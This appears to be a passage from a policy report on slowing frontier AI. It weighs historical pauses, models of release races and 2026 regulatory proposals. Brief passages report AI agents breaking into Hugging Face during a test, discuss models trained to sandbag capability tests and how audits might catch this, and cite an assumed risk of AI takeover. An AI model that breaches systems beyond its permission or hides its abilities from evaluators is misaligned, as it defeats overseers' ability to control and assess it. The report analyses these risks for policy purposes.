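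| AI slowdowns, 2026 | Yes, after the July break-in at Hugging Face | Rivals, investors and the cost of delay | Company executives | A fixed date or the company's own judgement |

The thalidomide review, the biologists' moratorium and the grounding of the MAX each lasted until someone had at least partly answered the safety question. Regulators with the legal power to refuse approval imposed the review and the grounding. The moratorium came from scientists who controlled the key materials and mostly depended on one funder.

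Legal power alone was not enough. The vaccine laboratory and the FAA both had it, but the laboratory did not pass on its own test results and the FAA did not know what Boeing knew. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes a judgement from the agency's 2001 case histories that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. That judgement fits leaded petrol better than the MAX, where officials also lacked the information.

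### Why developers pressed on

The Ethyl company bore almost none of the harm from leaded petrol, and federal law capped what a reactor owner would pay for an accident. An honest, well-informed developer in that position can still release too early, because it does not pay for most of the harm. A company that stands to pay heavily may also release too early, as Boeing did, because managers who do not know about a danger cannot take the possible loss into account.

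Competition made waiting expensive for Boeing, and for every AI company after ChatGPT. But a company can also rush without direct competition, as the Ethyl company did when patents protected it. Rivals can also wait together, as the biologists did, if each believes that the others will comply.

In principle, money a company has already spent should not affect whether it pauses, because hurrying cannot recover it. But that spending often brings continuing costs. The company must pay for staff, storage and interest while a product waits, and an AI model may lose its lead before it goes on sale. The biologists of 1974 stood to lose very little in these ways, but by late 1978 Genentech and Lilly had more to lose. Collingridge's dilemma implies that pausing is easiest early on, when people know least about the danger.

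Public demand was often harder to refuse than a company's because the public had a better argument. Polio and AIDS were killing people while regulators deliberated, and in both cases faster access probably prevented more deaths than it caused. A regulator who dismisses all such demand as ignorance will sometimes be badly wrong. Users who wanted GPT-4o back had a weaker case, but OpenAI gave in within a week.

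### Why reviewers let them

The AEC had to promote the industry it licensed, Boeing paid the people who checked its aircraft for the FAA, and General Motors could approve the Bureau of Mines' manuscripts on leaded petrol. Even honest reviewers could go wrong under these arrangements, because they had more to lose by raising an alarm than by accepting a reassuring answer. The biologists were an exception. They helped to write the rules for their own work but were still strict, possibly because laboratory staff would have been the first to be infected by anything that escaped.

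The burden of proof explains much of the difference between Robert Kehoe's success with leaded petrol and Merrell's failure with thalidomide. Neither product's critics could prove that it would harm the public, but only Merrell had to prove that its product was safe. Andersen and Clubb, in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, observe that policymakers often respond to an early warning only once someone has estimated the cost of doing nothing. That estimate is hard to make until people have been hurt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that by the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

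The speed of the harm also mattered. Bad polio vaccine revealed itself within weeks, while lead took decades to produce comparable evidence.

Rare accidents cause a similar problem. A 1975 study cited in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) estimated the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. Fifty reactors would have to run without such an accident for about 15 years to rule out the higher figure with 95 per cent confidence, and for about 1,500 years to rule out a rate just above the lower one.

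### A two-company release game

A small game shows how several of these pressures combine. Suppose two companies share a market worth 10. If they release at the same time, whether early or late, each earns 5. If only one releases early, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Each early release causes harm of 6, of which the company responsible bears 1. A late release, which follows a proper review, causes no harm. The table gives each company's earnings minus the harm it bears.

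| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 7 |
| A releases early | A gets 7, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Company A does better by releasing early whatever Company B does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B waits, and 4 instead of 2 if B releases early. The same is true for B, so both release early and get 4 each, although each would get 5 if both waited. The two releases cause 12 units of harm, and people outside the companies bear 10 of them, which equals the value of the whole market.

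Now suppose a company that releases early bears an amount *b* of the 6 in harm it does. If its rival waits, the company gets 8 − *b* by going early and 5 by waiting. If its rival goes early, it gets 5 − *b* by going early and 2 by waiting. In both cases, going early adds 3 in sales and subtracts *b*, so waiting becomes each company's best choice once *b* is more than 3, which is half the harm. At *b* = 4, for example, a company that goes early gets 4 instead of 5 if its rival waits, and 1 instead of 2 if its rival goes early.

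A penalty can replace some of the liability. A company that bears only 1 unit of the harm will still wait if releasing early would also lose it a grant worth more than 2 units. The National Institutes of Health had roughly this power over American biologists. But the rule has to cover both companies. If A bears 4 units and B still bears 1, A waits and gets 2, B releases early and gets 7, and half of the original harm still occurs.

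The game assumes that companies know how much harm they will do, but Boeing's managers did not know this. It also assumes that nobody suffers while the companies wait. If the delay would harm patients by more than 12, as a lost polio season might, two early releases would be better for society, though not for the companies, and a rule preventing them would do more harm than good.

### What a race does to precautions

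In the game, a company chooses only when to release. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how careful developers would be while racing to build the first very powerful AI.

In the model, each team gets a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus its safety level wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Their *enmity* determines how they value a rival's success, which is worth 0.5 at half enmity and is as bad as a disaster at full enmity.

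The table applies their formulas to a case where capability also ranges from 0 to 1, so skill and cutting corners matter about equally.

| | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% |

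The danger increases with the number of teams and the enmity between them. More surprisingly, it also increases when teams know about each other's progress, because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete.

These results assume that only one team can win the prize and that each team chooses its precautions once, with no chance to stop, watch the others or change its mind. Several AI companies were selling similar models in 2026, which makes coming second less bad than it is at full enmity. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, so their teams are more cautious than a company that could leave most of the harm to others.

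### When a release cannot be undone

Gans's argument for early release, raised in connection with the 2023 pause letter, was that people learn about harms by using a product. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds that people can learn by waiting, as tests finish or side effects appear among existing users. The paper assumes that a company can expand a technology but never shrink it.

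To see why this matters, suppose a product will last ten years. It has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and bringing benefits of 10 a year, and a 20 per cent chance of causing damage of 30 a year. The table compares releasing it to everyone immediately, releasing it to a tenth of users for the first year, and waiting a year.

| | Full release now | A tenth of users for a year | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
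| The maker can withdraw it, and either use or tests reveal the danger in a year | 74 | 72.2 | 72 |
| The maker cannot withdraw it, and either use or tests reveal the danger in a year | 20 | 66.8 | 72 |
| The maker cannot withdraw it, and only use reveals the danger | 20 | 66.8 | 18 |

Full release is slightly better than waiting if the maker can withdraw the product. If it cannot, waiting is much better, but only if the maker learns something during the wait. In the last row, the maker learns nothing during the year's wait and then releases the product to everyone, so the expected gain is smaller than if it had not waited. The limited release does fairly well in every row.

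Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend something close to a limited release. Their *adaptive speed limit* caps how far a company may develop or deploy a technology by each date, and the regulator sets the cap according to what people have learned so far. They prove that this rule gives the regulator the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned privately or how much risk it is willing to take. The company in their model is at least as willing to take risks as society is, so if it chooses to go slower than the cap, the slower pace is also better for society.

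The proof assumes that there is only one company and that a regulator can measure how far the technology has spread and enforce the cap. A cap on only one of two rivals would have the same weakness as a liability rule that covered only one.

One paper argues that the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful models had done no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The paper's current version dates from 2 June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its conclusion may still be right, since the pause would have ended long before anyone could study such agents.

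### When rivals can hold back together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Each company can develop at any speed from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which might represent progress in safety research, rises at a steady speed *g* below one. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster may strike and permanently end both companies' profits. *Pacing* means keeping level with the threshold.

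A company's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. In the simplest version, disaster strikes at a constant rate *λ* while the leader is above the threshold. The outcome depends on how *λ* compares with two limits. (An outcome is stable if neither company can gain by departing from it.)

| Rate of disaster | Outcome |
|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing is stable, and permanent pacing is not |
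| *λ* between that limit and (1 − *g*)*α* | Both racing and pacing are stable |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is stable, and permanent racing is not |

The lower limit is the profit growth that both companies give up by pacing together. If the risk is smaller than that, they earn more by racing, even counting the chance of ruin. If the risk is above the upper limit, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Between the two limits, both would usually earn more by pacing, but a company that slows down needs its rival to slow down in response.

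The limits can be high. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1. Those rates mean a 39 and a 63 per cent chance of disaster over a period in which a racing company would multiply its profit by about seven if its rival stood still. Companies that cared only about profit would therefore race despite a 30 per cent chance of disaster over that period. If safety improves faster, at *g* = 0.9, the chances fall to about 10 and 18 per cent, because pacing then gives up less growth.

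Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company sees its rival's progress only when a model is deployed, the rival can build a lead before anyone responds. At intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if the delay before progress becomes visible is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators who can reveal internal progress. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could not respond to each other, whereas the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can threaten to race if a rival does.

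The model leaves out harm to people outside the two companies. If the companies cared about those losses, pacing would be easier to sustain. More importantly, a disaster in the model ruins both companies, so each has a strong selfish reason to prevent one. This assumption fits a catastrophe that would close the whole AI industry much better than it fits lead poisoning, which cost the Ethyl company little. Pacing also requires the companies to agree about the risk, because a company that thinks the danger is small will keep racing. In September 2026, Dario Amodei was calling for slower progress while Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

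### Disasters are easier to remember than delays

People remember disasters that followed rushed releases but rarely hear about safe products that were held back too long, which can make warnings seem more reliable than they are.

Suppose companies develop 100 products, of which 10 are dangerous. Critics warn about 8 of the dangerous ones and 27 of the 90 safe ones. A regulator who stopped every product that drew a warning would have stopped 35, of which 27 were harmless. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on how much harm the other 8 would have done and how long the safe ones would have been delayed. A historian who studies only the 10 disasters will find an ignored warning in 8 of them and may conclude that regulators should have listened, without counting the 27 false alarms.

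*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three cases in which people held back a technology despite its large benefits. Jeffrey Heninger, Korzekwa's colleague at the research group AI Impacts, studied the cases.

- Geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and campaigners have largely prevented even small experiments.
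- Many countries have restricted or banned nuclear power, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner. Researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Korzekwa thinks social norms did much to sustain pauses, especially when regulators could enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the FDA would have lost its standing in medicine as well as its chance of approval. Scientists were especially influential when a field was young. When the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

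A pause can also prolong itself by blocking the research that could end it. Opponents of geoengineering experiments objected that nobody had shown the technique to be safe, but showing that would have required experiments. The biologists avoided this problem by naming in advance a kind of safety measure that would let them resume.

These cases show that people can refuse a valuable technology for decades, but they are weaker evidence that people can refuse a profitable one. Korzekwa calls this his biggest reason for doubt. Nobody could easily charge the world for a cooler climate, and it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling a vaccine a month or two earlier. In the release game, even a small penalty is enough to make a company wait if it has little to gain by releasing early. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create.

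The nuclear case is also disputed. Korzekwa blames safety rules for a tenfold rise in American construction costs, and notes that costs rose much more gradually in France. Hansen and Tickner put more weight on inflation, expensive borrowing and weak demand for electricity. By late 1975, more than three years before Three Mile Island, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. Both may be partly right, because expensive borrowing adds more to the cost of a project that safety rules have already delayed.

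### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often precaution had been a mistake. Their review built on an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts, including some from industry, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as overregulation.

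They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. They relied on international scientific reviews where available, then on national reviews, and on journal articles when there were neither.

Only four of the 88 cases were false alarms. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. In most of the others, no government had acted, the critics had considered only one of several risks, or the measure had reduced one risk while increasing another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms was misplaced.

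The four cases are an odd collection. In 1971 American officials encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because they expected a crop disease to return, but it never did. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole country against an expected swine flu epidemic. The programme reached 40 million people and caused some deaths, but the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the threat was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this. The other two cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin and the slow approval of food irradiation, which kills germs in food.

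Food irradiation is the review's only clear example of officials keeping a useful technology off the market. The swine flu programme was closer to the opposite, a hurried mass release of a vaccine. The review therefore offers little direct evidence about how often a pause on a new technology is unnecessary.

Critics disputed the sorting. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) welcomed the attempt to test precaution against its record, but argued that the 2007 article used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as real. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group hostile to the agency's approach, objected in an article for Cambridge Network that the confidence judgements were subjective and that a scare could do harm without any government action. Parents who believed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism left their children unprotected, but the review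 did not count this as a false alarm because health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine.

That exclusion is reasonable in a study of regulation, but the treatment of unsettled cases matters more. Hansen and Tickner required good evidence that a risk did not exist, which put the burden of proof on anyone who alleged overreaction, the reverse of Kehoe's rule. If governments had acted in half of the unsettled cases and the risks in that half proved imaginary, false alarms would rise from four to about 19 of the 88. The list contains only precautions that somebody had complained about, so neither figure measures the share of all precautions that were mistaken.

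The method also misses delays that were too long even though the risk was real. AIDS drugs had serious side effects, so a regulator who investigated them was responding to a real risk, but patients could still die because the investigation took six months longer than necessary.

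## Which lessons apply to frontier AI

Leaded petrol, the Cutter vaccine and the 737 MAX did most or all of their harm to the public after they were sold. Most of the differences between frontier AI and the earlier cases make a pause harder, though a few make it easier.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Unlike a drug in storage, an AI model can do damage before its developer releases it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers had noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes treating AI like medicine, letting laboratories develop models at full speed but requiring thorough tests before a wide release. That would protect customers but would not have prevented the break-in. The nearest precedent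 is recombinant DNA, where the danger lay in the experiments. A pause on research is harder to impose and to check than a pause on sales.

Publishing a model's weights makes a later pause almost useless, because nobody can recall the copies. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A few chips are enough to run such a model, although training it takes many thousands. If a model runs only on the company's servers, the company can switch it off in a day, whereas removing lead from American petrol took more than twenty years.

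National rivalry also makes a pause harder. Biologists abroad were willing to wait in 1974, but no American law can stop a Chinese AI company. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

A frontier model also has many uses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could judge thalidomide as a sleeping pill, but the same AI model may write software, teach algebra and find weaknesses in a bank's security. A complete halt therefore deprives many people of something they use. But a developer can block one dangerous use and leave the rest available, which the makers of leaded petrol could not do.

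Finally, AI may speed up its own development. *Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI systems to build more capable ones, with less and less human work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This does not mean that AI progress is eight times as fast, but any real acceleration makes a pause more useful and also increases the progress developers give up by pausing.

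Restrictions on frontier AI would clearly be easier to enforce in one respect. Barnett notes that a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power. Inspectors looking for large training runs would therefore have far fewer places to visit than anyone supervising the sale of leaded petrol.

### What the cases suggest, and what people are proposing

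In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The table compares these and other current proposals with the safeguards that the earlier cases suggest.

| Safeguard | Earlier case | Current proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer who can refuse | Thalidomide | Mandatory testing, with power to block a model |
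| A pause that covers every competitor | Recombinant DNA | A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days |
| A stated condition for restarting | Recombinant DNA | Proof of safety before each new level of capability |
| Independent access to the facts | Missing for the 737 MAX | Embedded evaluators |
| An informed person who can stop the work | Missing at Boeing | A named owner for each decision |
| A maker that pays for harm | The Cutter vaccine | Liability in the courts |
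| Action before lock-in | Missing for nuclear power | Tracking of AI chips |

### A reviewer who can block a model

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A government agency, or private organisations that it authorises, would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

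His November proposal covers more stages of a model's development and use. According to a summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block training, internal use or release.

The FAA is an uncomfortable precedent for AI regulation because it had the power to refuse approval of the 737 MAX but did not know what Boeing knew. Thezvi fears that companies could satisfy a legal duty to write risk reports without revealing much. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. A company could also train a model to do badly on capability tests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that auditors could often detect this by training the model further on the tested skill and seeing whether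 hidden ability appears.

The government could also use the power to block a model to punish a company it dislikes. Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against favouritism. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with a similar power. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

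### A waiting period for every company

Amodei's proposed speed limit would stop a company, for roughly the first 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more powerful new model to improve later ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that an agency could extend the wait considerably, with narrow exceptions for safety work. The company could keep doing research with its older models, so the rule would slow self-improvement without halting it. Because the law would cover all the leading American developers, none of them would lose ground to another by obeying it. The companies in the release game needed the same protection.

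The effect of a wait depends on how often new models appear. The table shows what share of a model's time as its company's best would pass before it could help build a successor. It includes Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait and a nine-month version from the AI Futures Project.

| Wait | A new model every 180 days | A new model every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 16% |
| 60 days | 33% | 67% |
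| 90 days | 50% | 100% |
| Nine months | 100% | 100% |

A fixed wait therefore has more effect as development speeds up. The AI Futures Project suggests that people who doubt AI will improve itself quickly could accept such a rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that Claude might need only six more generations to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Even that overstates the delay, because research would continue during the waits.

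A company could try to avoid the rule by introducing many small improvements, none of them "significantly more powerful" than the last, or by calling ordinary research safety work. Auditors would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this, but it would drop the exception for safety work if it proved too easy to abuse.

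### Four ways to slow the frontier

For his fifth principle, Amodei describes two possible laws. One would limit how much computing power companies use to make models more capable. The other, which he prefers, would ban them from training or using models above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards. The AI Futures Project had worked out four options in more detail that summer.

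| Rule | How auditors would check it | How a company might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause, with all computing power serving outside customers | Confirm that no chips are training models | Stockpile training data for the restart |
| At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Inspect how the company uses its chips | Have a customer generate training data and send it back |
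| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Examine what newer models are doing | Disguise AI research as other work |
| A limit on each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, such as 1% a month | Ask outside assessors to estimate the risk | Press the assessors for lower estimates |

The second option deals with the difficulty of telling safety research from work on new capabilities, because a company that used its published share to make models more capable would pay for all the work and give the results to its rivals.

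The group prefers the fourth option in principle, because it rewards companies for reducing danger and lets them move quickly when they can show that doing so is safe. But it depends on assessors who can estimate something nobody has measured. The suggested limit is also high. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30 per cent. The group proposes this limit only because it assumes, for illustration, that AI development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Anyone who thinks the danger is far lower has little reason to accept such a limit.

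### A condition for moving on

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own plan. They want a limit on how far AI may surpass people, and companies could raise that limit as safety methods improve. Before moving up a level, a company would have to prove that it had protected itself against that level's risks. The first test would be whether people could see and understand what a model was doing.

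This resembles the condition that ended the biologists' moratorium, but the biologists could test whether a weakened strain of bacteria survived outside the laboratory. OpenAI proposes to measure capability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Because perplexity measures ability rather than safety, it could help decide when a company needs stronger safeguards, but not whether those safeguards work.

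According to UA.News, OpenAI does not explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. This is a serious gap because a company that sets its own condition can change it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to stop.

### Who can look, and who can stop

Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and September's voluntary White House accord recommends similar steps. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, objects that many of the likely evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. Having a regulator choose and pay the evaluators would weaken this objection and also avoid the FAA's mistake with Boeing.

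Evaluators can reveal a problem, but someone else has to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a named person be responsible for every important decision, including those about training. The company would record the evidence, the objections and the decision before acting. It would also have to show that someone had used or tested the power to stop work, or admit that no one had. Eventually, an outside supervisor would also have the power to stop work.

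Under the same proposal, companies would publish how long they take to build a model and how long reviewers take to check it. If a company builds a model every eight weeks and reviewers take ten weeks to check each one, the reviewers fall two weeks further behind with each model.

One laboratory could start publishing this information without slowing down or waiting for its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms, such as football referees and trading halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. But they listed only rules that survived, so their study can't measure how many voluntary rules disappeared. A named person also needs the facts, which Boeing's chief project engineer said he had lacked.

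### Liability

Some opponents of new safety rules would rely mainly on the courts. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 proposal, would require large developers to disclose how they manage risks, let existing law govern claims for damage, and bar several kinds of state AI law for three years. The government would not regulate how companies develop AI.

The Cutter case shows that a court can make a company pay for harm that its regulator failed to prevent. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation, and thinks obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. The standard he describes covers harm that a company causes by failing to take reasonable care, so it is narrower than the standard under which Cutter had to pay.

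Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that courts can't deal with the worst cases, because liability depends on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards. In the release game, a company waited only if it had to bear more than half of the harm it caused. A company worth $1.3 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in late November, could not pay for half of any harm above $2.6 trillion. Liability therefore works best for ordinary injuries, and gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over.

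### Keeping the ability to stop later

A government that does not want a pause today may want one in five years. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave it unable to impose one. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. The first group includes training a catastrophically dangerous model, even if the developer never releases it, because no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The second includes society's growing dependence on AI, which is the lock-in Collingridge described.

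Barnett would keep the option open by having governments track new chips and move large groups of them into data centres that inspectors can monitor. Governments could then forbid training runs above a certain size. This would work only while dangerous models need many chips. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 after two years at the slow end of that range, and about 28 at the fast end. Inspectors could not find every group of 28 chips, so at that rate governments would also have to restrict some AI research.

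Both American parties support tracking chips, mainly to keep them out of China. A recent scandal shows how hard tracking can be. In November, the Commerce Department restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply advanced chips to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Commerce had investigated the company for months in 2025 before passing the case to the Justice Department.

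### Why a long pause becomes harder to police

Suppose two rival countries agree to stop improving their most capable models. Each needs to know that it will have time to find out and respond if the other secretly resumes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how that time shrinks during a pause that both sides obey.

Companies keep installing chips to serve their customers, and a government could secretly use those chips for research. For example, if a secret project needs 120 units of research, a country that can do 10 units a month would need a year. With enough chips to do 20 a month, it would need six months.

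In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year. When the pause begins, one country is six months behind the other and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, even though neither country has cheated and the gap between their models hasn't changed. Inspectors therefore have to watch more closely each year, until inspection costs more than at least one country gains from the agreement.

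| Conditions | How long both countries have reason to comply |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspection costs twice as much | No time at all |

The international pause in the AI Futures Project's plan would last five years, longer than any of these. If the two countries had equal computing power, the one behind could catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

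Gan's figures are an illustration, not a forecast of when a real agreement would fail, because he assumes how much each country values cooperation and how fast it adds chips. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow the process, while better training methods would speed it up. Anthropic has suggested the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a global pause, according to Scientific American. Those treaties did not have quite this problem, because ordinary commerce did not make a secret missile programme faster every year. A national waiting period of 60 to 90 days would end long before the growth in chips mattered much.

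### Delayed benefits and ground lost to China

The simplest objection to slowing AI is that people would have to wait for its benefits. If a better model would help medicine save 100,000 lives a year, a six-week delay would mean about 11,500 more deaths. To outweigh those deaths, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million people by at least 0.12 percentage points. Nobody can measure so small a change, so whether the delay seems worthwhile depends on how dangerous one already thinks AI is.

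Some of the harm from a pause is avoidable. Patients and researchers could keep using existing models, and under the AI Futures Project's first option they would have all the companies' computing power. Amodei notes that drug approval typically takes seven or eight years. Approving good drugs faster might therefore make up for a six-week delay in AI.

Many people also fear that if America slowed down, China would overtake it. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI are too brief to justify sacrificing safety rules. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. But this evidence also supports the fear, since a country with such a small lead could lose it during a short pause.

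The AI Futures Project gives a better answer. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and would have less to copy or steal. Gan assumes the same in an example where the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's work. This is why the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month gap if the leader stops.

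However, Gan finds that some American rules could make the world less safe if China kept racing. A limit on monthly risk, or a rule that only older models may do AI research, would slow American companies most when AI was already very capable. China could then catch up at the most dangerous stage. Reserving computing power for customers would spread the delay more evenly over time. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, because it thinks extra time is most useful then. Which approach is safer depends largely on whether China slows down too.

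Better protection against theft and tighter limits on chip exports would help in either case. But export limits may make an agreement harder to reach. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

### Incumbents, premature rules and a rush at the end

David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The accusation became more credible in October 2026, after the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are arguing about AI in public. This only partly answers the accusation, since the public saw the draft only through a leak. Audits would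 also take up a larger share of a new competitor's budget than of Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

Rules written too early may also miss the real danger. Amodei used this argument to explain why Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that this is a problem but warns that mature research could take decades. He recommends that companies adopt rough safety rules early and revise them often, much as they improve their products.

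The history of the recombinant DNA guidelines supports him. Congress could similarly let an agency adjust the thresholds instead of writing fixed numbers into law. An agency can also weaken a rule for commercial reasons, so it would need to publish the evidence for each change.

The last objection is that a pause may end in a rush. In Gan's example, a company that stopped for a year would restart with four times as much computing power and could do research about twice as fast. It might also have stockpiled training data. A regulator could reduce the rush by releasing research computing power in stages.

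What people learn during the pause matters more. Gan assumes that a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. If that were true, the company would restart faster but much more safely. The figure comes from a scenario, though, and nobody has measured how much a year of research improves safety. If the researchers learned nothing, people would face the same dangers with less time to respond.

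### American legislation in December 2026

Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI or agreed on its main parts by early December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in several areas but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

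The FRONTIER Act, a leading bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The original version would have prevented states from adding their own requirements on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would keep stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, Lau and colleagues report, but Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

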